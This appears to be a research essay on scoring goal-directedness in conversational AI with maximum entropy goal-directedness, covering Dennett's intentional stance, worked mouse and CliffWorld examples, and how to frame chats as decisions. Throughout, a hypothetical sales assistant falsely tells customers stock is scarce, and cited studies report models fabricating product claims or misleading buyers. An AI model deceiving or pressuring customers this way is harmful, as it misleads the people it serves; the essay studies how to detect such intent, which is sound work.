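# Maximum-entropy and predictive measures of goal-directedness for conversational AI

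## Influence, intent and scoring behaviour by prediction

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing some outcome. One way to measure it is to assume the system has a particular goal, predict its behaviour from that assumption, and see how good the predictions are. The best-developed score of this kind is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and tested on simulated agents in a small grid world. Such a score is much harder to apply to conversation, but people would like to measure goal-directedness there because a chatbot that talks to customers or voters may be trying to change what they think.

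Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its sales assistant. The assistant keeps telling customers that only two of an item are left, although the warehouse holds hundreds, and customers who read this buy more often. Whether the assistant makes the claim in order to get the sale is a separate question from its effect on customers, and harder to answer.

An experiment can measure how a sales agent's claim that only two items are left affects sales, by showing the claim to a random half of visitors and comparing the two groups. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) plans a similar test of a real sales agent, comparing revenue per visitor with and without the agent on live traffic. A further comparison changes the model but keeps the interface, catalogue tools and system prompt fixed, so that any remaining difference comes from the model's weights. But the measured effect doesn't depend on why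 the agent made the claim. If a faulty stock database always showed two items left, an honest assistant repeating that number would produce the same sales figures as an assistant using it to deceive visitors.

Transcripts show the assistant's conduct more directly, but they still don't show its purpose. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a support agent misleads a laptop buyer with vague promotional talk without making a clearly false claim. A count of false statements gives zero, while a measure of how far the buyer's beliefs end up from the laptop's real features gives 0.6, a high value. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a judge uses a checklist to mark whether a service agent used pressure or urgency, whether it contradicted a known policy fact, and whether the customer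 noticed. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compares three sales pitches for the same product, a case. The original model doesn't mention the material, a retrained version mentions "high-quality materials", and a version retrained differently fabricates the claim that the case is silicone. Findings like these may be enough to protect buyers, but they don't show whether a model wrote "silicone" to win the sale or because the word is common in product listings.

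### The four axes of manipulation

Whether the purpose matters depends on how one defines manipulation, and definitions differ. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted the existing definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. If a shop trained its assistant on completed sales, and falsely claiming that stock is scarce increases sales, then the assistant had an incentive to make that claim. It may still not have learned to do so, because it had too little data or training. A model can also learn a behaviour without an incentive, as when it picks up false urgency from imitating advertising copy although nobody rewarded it for a sale.

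*Intent* is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that produce the behaviour by accident. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not absolve its designers of responsibility.

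*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. For example, a customer who takes the stock figure for a plain report from the warehouse doesn't see how the system is using it to influence them. *Harm* is whether the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted. Judging this requires estimating what would have happened otherwise and deciding what counts as worse, and both are difficult. A customer hurried into buying a coat may like it, and might have bought the same coat a week later anyway.

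Definitions of manipulation differ on intent. Carroll and colleagues cite one by Susser and co-authors that requires intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions, and one by Baron that requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Kenton and co-authors, writing about language agents, leave intent out altogether. One practical reason to omit it is that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it would be enough. But a definition without intent also covers accidents. A system that tries random actions during training and once happens on a covert, harmful and rewarded one would count as a manipulator.

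Most American state and federal law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, although courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. So the shop may be liable for its stock claims whatever the assistant intended. Claiming that the assistant *meant* to mislead requires evidence on the intent axis. A goal-directedness score is relevant to that axis but not to the other three, which require facts about the assistant's training, what customers understood, and how they fared.

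### Dennett's intentional stance

The definition of intent above depends on whether one "can understand" a system as planning. With enough imagination, one can understand almost anything that way, so the definition needs a rule for when doing so is justified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that ascribing goals and beliefs to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does.

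Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent can predict a good chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces stand, then looking for the best move. Predicting the moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance) is hopeless in practice. People take the intentional stance without noticing. For example, anyone shown a mouse with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at the other can say which way the mouse will run.

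In that early paper, the stance is a pragmatic choice that one can take up or drop at will. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that although we are free to choose the stance, its success or failure is "perfectly objective". Astrology, for example, is also a strategy for predicting people, but it does not work. On his view, a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense of the word, and no further fact is needed to make it one.

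Dennett himself raised the worry that the test is too easy to pass, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replied that this ascription adds no predictive power, because the audience already knew what the lectern would do and he had chosen the desire to fit.

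If a sales assistant writes "only two left" in every conversation, including to people who have already paid, the rule "it always writes this" predicts its behaviour at least as well as a desire for sales does. Attributing the goal becomes useful when it predicts variation, such as the assistant using the line when a customer hesitates, dropping it after payment, and writing something gentler to a customer who has complained about pressure. A goal has to predict behaviour better than some alternative does, and much of the result depends on which alternative is chosen.

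Dennett also noted that the intentional stance predicts some descriptions of behaviour and not others. It cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may predict with great confidence that he will side with the unions against his party. In chess, it seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It therefore gives a range of more and less likely options. Similarly, a goal might well predict what kind of reply the assistant gives next, but not its every word.

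### Turning prediction into a number

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considered how good a prediction is when it only shifts the odds. He used a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program had printed them all as alternating black and white bars, with varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars of ten, except for the following dots" takes far fewer when the noise is light, but saves nothing when the noise hides the bars. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. He also made this point using gambling. Someone who bets on the next dot according to the bars, and allows for the noise when setting the odds, will do better than chance and grow rich, which would hardly happen if the pattern were an illusion.

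Bits and winnings are quantities, and from here it is a short step to a score for goals. The step needs a few terms.

A *conversational policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks its next reply given the conversation so far. A *probability distribution* lists the possible options with a probability for each, adding up to one. When a customer hesitates, for example, a sales assistant's policy might give a 70% probability to claiming low stock and 10% each to describing the item, asking what the customer needs, and offering a discount. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, here 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. It serves as a hypothesis about what the system pursues, and the numbers don't have to be found inside the model.

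The score for a prediction is its *log-probability*: the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had given to what then happened. A forecaster who gave 70% to the low-stock claim scores ln 0.7, or about −0.36, when it comes, and ln 0.1, or about −2.30, when the assistant offers a discount instead. Zero is a perfect score, and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the *nat*. Logarithms suit the purpose because the scores for successive replies simply add up, and because a forecaster gets the best average by stating the true probabilities. Bluffing costs points, as four forecasts of the same assistant show:

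| Forecast for a low-stock claim | For each of the other three replies | Average score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 16.7% | −1.02 |
| 70% | 10% | −0.94 |
| 97% | 1% | −1.40 |

The first forecaster knows nothing about the assistant and gives all four replies equal probability. The last expects the assistant to lie about stock nearly every time. It scores slightly worse than the first, because the assistant doesn't lie about stock in three replies out of ten, and each of those lowers the forecaster's score sharply. A useful model of a goal-seeking system therefore has to allow for some actions that don't serve the goal.

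No forecast can average better than −0.94 here, because the assistant's replies are themselves random. *Entropy* measures this randomness as the average of minus the log-probability under the true distribution, or −Σ p ln p. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin with two heads has zero, and this assistant has 0.94. A better average score corresponds exactly to a shorter description, which is the link to Dennett's pictures. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which it gives probability p, so recording the assistant's replies takes 2 bits each for someone who knows nothing and an average of 1.36 bits each for someone with the right forecast.

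The forecast still has to be derived from the goal. Suppose that the low-stock claim closes more sales than the other three replies, which do equally well. Someone who assumes that the assistant wants sales will then put extra probability on that claim and split the rest evenly, as in the third row. This forecast gains 0.45 nats per reply over a uniform one. MEG reports this kind of gain, and it also has a rule for how much extra probability the better reply should get. But someone could arrive at the same 70% by counting old transcripts, without assuming a goal. The two methods are indistinguishable in a single situation, and a forecast based on a goal might do better than one tailored to past replies only across many different situations.

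### A graded score and a yes-or-no verb

MacDermott and colleagues define behaviour as goal-directed "to the extent that" the hypothesis of a goal predicts it well. Their measure is graded because a gain in predictive accuracy can take any value between zero and some maximum. They contrast it with earlier work by Kenton and co-authors that sorts systems into agents and non-agents. The graded version seems closer to Dennett, who saw "no magic moment" on the way from a thermostat to a person, only differences of degree, though very large ones.

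"The assistant intended to mislead her" is either true or false, rather than a matter of degree, and a regulator or a newspaper will want to know which. A threshold can turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no answer, as a speed limit does. But a speed limit relies on a shared unit and long experience of what happens at higher speeds. Intent has no agreed threshold, as Carroll and colleagues note, and nobody has the experience needed to set one in nats.

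It is also not obvious that a threshold is the right thing to look for. Many people think of an intention as an inner state that a system either has or lacks. On that view, good predictions are evidence of the state, sometimes strong evidence, but a score can mislead. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires consists in this predictive success. He accepted the consequence that two rival interpretations may predict a person about equally well, and that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants.

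Dennett used "Intentional", with a capital letter, to cover beliefs, desires and the like, and warned that intending to do something is a narrower notion. Treating the shop's assistant as seeking sales may predict its behaviour very well, but it does not follow that the assistant intended the customer to hold a false belief about the warehouse. That belief could be a means to the sale or a by-product of the way the assistant talks.

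It is therefore unclear whether anyone can compute such a score for a conversation, where the possible replies are practically endless and the outcome may be another person's mental state. Even if someone can, it is unclear whether a score of any number of nats would be enough to conclude that the model intended to manipulate the person it was talking to.

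## How maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined and computed

The 70% forecast for the sales assistant's low-stock claim repeated the assistant's true probabilities. In MEG, the forecast has to follow from a goal. MacDermott and colleagues first choose which variable in a causal model counts as the system's decision and which as the outcome it may be pursuing. For every average utility the system could reach, they work out the most random policy that reaches it. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour. The score is how many nats better this prediction is than a uniform guess.

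### Choosing the variables

A causal model is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it.

MacDermott and colleagues use as their main example a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The variable S is the side the cheese is on, D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. The mouse can sense where the cheese is, so an arrow runs from S to D. Arrows also run from S and D to T, because the mouse gets the cheese only if it goes to the correct side.

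To test whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese, one treats D as the decision variable and T as the target variable, then adds a utility that depends on T. Here, the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables and utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, warning that a yes-or-no target can give a different score from a fine-grained one, and that the score will be misleadingly low if the system pursues something nobody thought to include.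 But once the variables and utility are fixed, the score follows from the behaviour, so two people who calculate it will agree. The objection seems to show that a score means little without its list of variables.

### The most random policy at each level of success

A forecast that the system always takes the best action would give any mistake zero probability. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a mouse that found the cheese 99 times out of 100 would score infinitely worse than one that moved at random. MEG therefore considers every level of competence, so that imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed. For the mouse, these levels are all the average utilities from −1 (it always misses the cheese) to +1 (it always gets it).

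Many policies can have the same average utility. MEG uses the one with the highest entropy, following the *principle of maximum entropy* that the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Under this principle, one chooses the most random probability distribution that fits the known facts, because any other choice adds an assumption that the facts don't support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another justification that treats forecasting as a game. If an opponent may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the facts, the forecaster who uses the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected loss. MEG assumes only the average utility, so its forecast can't include a habit of turning left, for example, unless turning left helps the mouse get cheese.

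Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses *causal entropy*, which Brian Ziebart and co-authors introduced for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a goal from behaviour. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each decision given what the system could observe at the time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), a recent application of the same principle, explains that "causal" rules out information about the future. This restriction matters when the environment is random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long but safe path to its goal or a shortcut that may land it somewhere bad. If the calculation also counted the randomness of where the agent ends up, it would favour the shortcut because its outcome is unpredictable. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

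For a single decision, the most random policy with a given average utility always has the same form:

π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′])

Here E[U | d] is the expected utility of action d, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. This is the *soft-optimal policy*, and β is its *rationality parameter*. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exponential in the difference between their expected utilities. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the policy concentrates on the best action, and with negative β it favours the worse ones. Each average utility corresponds to one value of β, so one only has to search for a single number instead of searching through a whole set of policies.

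The definition of the score for a policy π and a utility function U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(D | observations) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and n is the number of options at each decision. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm is the score of the goal-based forecast, and the second is the score of a uniform guess.

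Researchers who have only records of behaviour can estimate the score by averaging over those records. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed β, but choosing the best β on the same records biases it slightly upward.

### The mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and its odds of going towards the cheese are 4 to 1. The soft-optimal policy weights the move towards the cheese by exp(β) and the move away by exp(−β), which gives odds of exp(2β) to 1. These odds are equal when exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

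A forecaster who uses this policy scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 when the mouse goes to the cheese and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 every time. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. Other values of β do worse:

| β | Forecast that the mouse goes to the cheese | Average score (nats) | Gain over a uniform guess |
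|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 67% | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.69 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.39 | 94% | −0.62 | 0.08 |
| infinite | 100% | −∞ | −∞ |

A perfect mouse, which always goes to the cheese, matches the last forecast exactly, so that forecast's average score is zero. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

Regular behaviour raises the MEG score only if it can be predicted from the goal. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, is as easy to predict as the perfect mouse. But it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict which way it will go. The best β is therefore zero, and so is the score.

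With two options, some β will always match how often the system takes the better one. More options make the test stricter. For example, the sales assistant might make the low-stock claim 70% of the time and give each of three other replies 10% of the time. If the claim leads to a sale in 30% of cases and each of the other replies in 10%, a β of about 9.7 reproduces this behaviour exactly, and the score is 0.45 nats. If one of the other replies, offering a discount, instead leads to a sale in 25% of cases, an assistant aiming for sales should offer discounts often, but this one still does so only 10% of the time. The best forecast then gives 53% to the claim, 32% to the discount and 7% to each of the other two, and the score falls to 0.31 nats. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases and only the effects of its replies on customers differ, so computing the score requires knowing those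 effects as well as having the transcripts.

### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure has three properties they think any such measure should have. One is that multiplying the utility by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Utilities of +1 and −1 express the same preference as +2 and −2, so they should get the same score. Doubling the utility halves the best β, so the forecast doesn't change.

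Ordinary maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning lacks this property when used to test a known utility. The method describes behaviour with a list of features, such as how often a driver brakes, and looks for a weight for each feature so that a soft-optimal policy has the same feature averages as the observed behaviour. It needs no separate β because larger weights already make the policy more decisive. But replacing the weighted features with a fixed utility effectively sets β to 1. The perfect mouse's average score is then −0.13 with a utility of ±1 and −0.018 with ±2, so the mouse seems more strongly directed at the doubled utility. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the utility instead lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82. MEG is 0.19 nats for this mouse with either utility.

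The score can't be negative, because β = 0 is always available and gives the uniform guess. It also can't exceed the sum of ln n over all the decisions, because no forecast can have an average log-probability above zero. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between two options and 1.39 for one choice among four, and it grows with each additional decision. A score of 0.69 is therefore the maximum for the mouse but half the maximum for the sales assistant, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

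The third property is that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If every policy leads to the same average utility, the most random policy with that average is the uniform one, so assuming the system has that goal predicts its actions no better than chance. For example, once a customer has paid, nothing the sales assistant writes can change whether the sale happens, so its replies from then on score zero for seeking that sale.

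Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases. In a grid with no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is technically as goal-directed as any other. The objection is correct, but it matters little if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A mouse's behaviour in a grid with no cheese can't show whether it wants cheese.

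In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt whether the third property covers this case, because the mouse does choose between different moves. As formally stated, the property only covers cases with no causal path from decision to utility. But the proof also works whenever all policies have the same expected utility, so the mouse scores zero for ending up in the hole.

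Under this definition, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, the same as one that finds it 80% of the time. The best β for the avoiding mouse is −ln 2, and a negative β counts as much as a positive one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's results are an accident, and reliable failure is as unlikely as reliable success. They also offer a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than a random policy, so the avoiding mouse gets −0.19. Anyone who suspects a sales assistant of pressing for sales would need the signed version, since the unsigned score would be just as high for an assistant that reliably drove customers away.

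### Decisions that depend on later decisions

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of an early one depends on what the system does later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the system sees the current state and chooses an action, and those two alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Here too, there is exactly one most random policy for each attainable average utility, and it has the soft-optimal form.

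An algorithm called *soft value iteration* finds this policy by working backwards from the last decision. It gives each action a value Q, made up of the utility at the current step plus the expected value V of the state that comes next:

Q_t(s, d) = E[ U_t + V_{t+1}(next state) ]

V_t(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q_t(s, d))

At the last step, Q is just the expected utility. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q). Gleave and Toyer call the formula above a softened maximum because every action contributes to V, though worse actions contribute less. Ordinary value iteration sets V to the value of the best action. With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, the softened maximum gives a V of about 1.31, and V approaches 1 as β grows.

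In a small example, the cheese is two squares away and the mouse makes two moves, both of which must be towards the cheese to reach it. The utility is still ±1 and β is still ln 2, so getting the cheese has a weight of exp(β) = 2 and missing it has a weight of exp(−β) = 0.5. After a correct first move, the mouse's options have weights of 2 and 0.5, so the forecast is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 80%. After a wrong first move, the cheese is out of reach, so both options have a weight of 0.5 and the forecast is 50%. The weight of each first move is the sum of the weights of the outcomes that can follow it. That is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for going towards the cheese and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for going away, so the probability of a correct first move is 71%. This is lower than the 80% for the second move because a correct first move only leads to the cheese if the second is also correct.

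It remains to find the best β. The slope of the average score with respect to β turns out to be very simple:

slope = E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U]

This is the average utility the system achieves minus the average utility the soft-optimal policy would achieve. β is too low if the system does better than the forecast implies, and too high if it does worse. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. The soft-optimal policy achieves 0 at β = 0, so β should rise, and 0.76 at β = 1, so β should fall. The two averages are equal at β = ln 2. The algorithm repeats this comparison, running soft value iteration again after each small change to β. It can't get stuck at a false peak because the average score has only one peak in β. For a system that always acts optimally, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges to the right value.

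The second term in the slope is the average utility of a policy that the system may never have followed. Calculating it requires running that policy in the environment or a simulation of it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that observing a system is not enough to compute MEG, although computing it doesn't require writing out a full causal model.

The calculation also treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard find this unrealistic when other agents are present. If two mice compete for the same cheese, for example, the best move for each depends on what the other is about to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods that explicitly represent both agents soon require too much computation, because the amount grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In a conversation, the other agent is the user, and MEG would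 have to assign fixed probabilities to the user's responses.

### Scoring a system whose goal is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence users' preferences in some unknown direction. They extend MEG to a whole class of utility functions by computing the score for each one and taking the highest. The class can contain every utility function of a chosen target variable. For the mouse and its cheese, scale invariance reduces the class to three hypotheses: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The class is infinite for target variables with more possible values.

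This extension makes the choice of target more important. If the target included the system's own actions, some utility function would reward exactly the actions it took, and every deterministic system would get the maximum score. The target should therefore be something the actions bring about, though not necessarily the final outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome.

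To search a large class of utility functions, the algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. It alternates between adjusting β as before and adjusting θ so that the utility predicts the behaviour better. The change to θ follows the same pattern as the slope for β, comparing the utility's average response to θ in the situations the system reaches with its average response in those the soft-optimal policy reaches. Because of a misprint, the published pseudocode computes the new θ by adding the step to β. The step should be added to the old θ, as in Gleave and Toyer's corresponding algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning.

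In inverse reinforcement learning, when a neural network replaces the weighted features, the soft-optimal policy is no longer the most random one that matches the observed features. Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice. MEG avoids the theoretical problem because it holds only one quantity fixed, the average utility, and this is possible for a utility function of any shape.

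But the search for θ, unlike the search for β, can get stuck on a utility function that is better than its neighbours without being the best. The resulting score is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum over the class. If researchers also have to estimate the values by sampling, the bound becomes approximate.

### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square upward. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The researchers built agents that pursue this reward and measured their goal-directedness with respect to both the true reward and the best utility function over squares they could find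 with a small neural network.

One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The agent followed the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

As the goal gets larger, the score for the true reward falls by half, although the agent is optimal throughout. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score for the best utility function found hardly changes. This is because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares even when others would do, as shown by maps of where it spends its time. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's route more precisely than the true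 reward does, so it scores higher. The highest-scoring utility function can therefore be narrower than the goal the researchers gave the agent.

The score for the true reward rises again from three goal squares to four, which doesn't fit the explanation, and MacDermott and colleagues don't comment on it. With a single goal square, the search over utility functions gives 34.3, less than the 37.8 that the true reward achieves. If the network can represent the true reward, the best utility function must score at least 37.8, so the search probably fell short. That is consistent with a lower bound, but a low score from this algorithm may only reflect a poor search.

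These scores are hard to judge as high or low because the maximum depends on the number of actions and the length of an episode, and the paper gives neither. With four actions, for example, an agent would need at least 28 decisions to reach 37.8 nats.

In the other experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Share of random actions | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
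|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the true reward drops from 37.8 with no random actions to 2.4 with 10%, which is more than randomness alone can explain. If there are four possible actions and one in ten is chosen at random, someone who knew the agent's exact probabilities would lose about a quarter of the maximum score and still get roughly 28 nats. The score for the best utility found, 26.1, is close to that.

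A likely cause is that the soft-optimal policy assumes that mistakes that lose a lot of utility are much rarer than mistakes that lose a little. The agents in this experiment made random moves as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. Suppose that half of an agent's choices are between two actions that differ by 1 in utility, the other half are between two that differ by 10, and the agent picks the worse action 10% of the time in both. A β of 2.2 fits the minor choices perfectly, but it makes a mistake in a major choice so improbable that each one adds 22 nats to the log loss. The best compromise is a β of about 0.26, which gives the better action in a minor choice a probability of only 57%, although the agent takes it 90% of the time. In CliffWorld, a learned utility function could avoid the problem by giving the cliff a smaller penalty than it really has. MacDermott and colleagues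 don't discuss the collapse, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a system that pursues a known goal nearly all the time can still score very low for that goal if the rate of its occasional errors doesn't depend on how much utility is at stake.

The experiments show that the algorithms run and that the scores mostly move in the expected direction. The researchers ran them on a laptop, in a world of 40 squares, with agents whose goals the researchers had chosen. The experiments measured each agent only in the situations it normally meets, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change if those situations change.

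### A classifier in place of a chosen goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid the heavy computation that such calculations require. They compare how likely a policy is under different procedures for generating policies, rather than testing a particular goal. One procedure picks a policy completely at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then takes a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places, so a good policy has to look many steps ahead. The score is the ratio of the policy's probabilities under two of these procedures. They generate many policies with each procedure and train a classifier to tell them apart, instead of calculating the ratio directly.

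In one experiment, researchers generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, and optimal policies for half of them. The most useful feature for a classifier telling these policies from random ones was whether a policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed chose such actions less often and kept more future states within reach.

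Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, with a training signal from every token, ten random tokens or just one. A classifier given the models' internal activations could rank them by how sparse the signal had been, even for models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This measurement takes much less computation than MEG and works on a real language model. But in this experiment it detects how the model was trained, and the link between a sparse training signal and the pursuit of distant goals is only an analogy. It also doesn't identify the goal, so it wouldn't help to decide whether a sales assistant was trying to make a sale.

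## Describing a conversation as a series of decisions

In CliffWorld, the agent's choice was a direction, its situation was a square on a grid, and the outcome was whether it reached the goal. A conversation isn't already divided up this way, so before anyone can compute a score for a chatbot, they have to decide what counts as a choice, what information the chatbot had when making it, and which outcome to test. They also need a way to find out how users would have responded to different replies.

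### Tokens, replies and types of reply

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Treating each token as a decision matches how the model works, since it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. But few of these choices depend on a goal. After "only two left in", the next token is almost certain to be "stock", whatever the assistant's goal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum score is 11.5 nats per token, or about 1,150 nats for a reply of 100 tokens, and a goal like making a sale can account for very little of that. The expected utility of a single token is also hard to calculate, because it is an average over everything the assistant might write next. For example, "only" could begin "only two left" or "only you can decide".

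One could instead treat the whole reply as the decision, which is closer to what the customer experiences, but then two replies that differ by a comma count as different actions. For replies of a fixed length, this choice also gives the same score as treating each token as a decision. Nothing happens between tokens, so the most random way to pick a sequence is the same whether the model picks it all at once or one token at a time.

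The third option is to sort replies into a few types. Early user simulators used such types, called dialogue acts, according to *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, a seller describes a house with five features and can tell the truth about, lie about or omit each one, which gives 3⁵ = 243 types of reply. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had a language model rate each persuasive message from 0 to 2 on its appeals to logic, emotion and authority, which allows 27 combinations.

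Coding utterances by type removes the grammar and keeps the choices that seem to matter, but it hides differences within a type. A seller whose house is in a noisy area might describe the traffic as part of the neighbourhood's charm, or answer a question about noise by praising a nearby bakery. Coding for truth, lies and omissions counts the bakery answer as an omission and has no obvious category for the description of traffic as charm. If the seller influences buyers mainly through such wording, the score will not reflect that influence.

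The number of types also affects the score. Suppose there are three types of reply, and false scarcity claims are the best for sales. An assistant that always makes such a claim scores ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If a researcher splits one of the other types into ten subtypes, the same assistant scores ln 12 = 2.48 nats. Researchers should therefore fix the types before they look at the outcomes. Otherwise they could also classify replies as "pressuring" because customers bought something afterwards, and the coding would then assume the result.

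### What the assistant can see

The assistant's replies can depend on its instructions, the messages so far and anything it has looked up, such as a stock figure, but not directly on what the customer believes, because the assistant never sees that. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example of a mouse that doesn't know where it is or where the cheese is, but can smell which direction the cheese is in at each step. The mouse's problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent gets only clues about the true state. The algorithms in their paper, however, are for processes in which the agent sees the state itself.

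The standard solution is to use the whole history as the state. If h is the conversation so far and d is the assistant's next reply, the probability that the customer responds with o is

P(o | h, d) = Σ P(b | h) · P(o | b, d)

where the sum runs over every belief b the customer might have. Each belief counts in proportion to how likely it is given the conversation. Adding the reply and the response to the old history gives the new one. The current history and the reply therefore determine the probabilities of the next history, which is all a Markov decision process requires, and the assistant can see all of it.

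The drawback is that histories almost never repeat. With 243 types of reply, a seller can produce about 7 × 10²³ sequences of replies in ten turns, without counting what the buyer says. In practice, researchers have to summarise the history, for example by recording whether the customer has hesitated, complained or paid. But a summary can leave out something important. If it omits the number of items in stock, an honest assistant that says "two left" whenever the database shows two will seem to make the claim at random.

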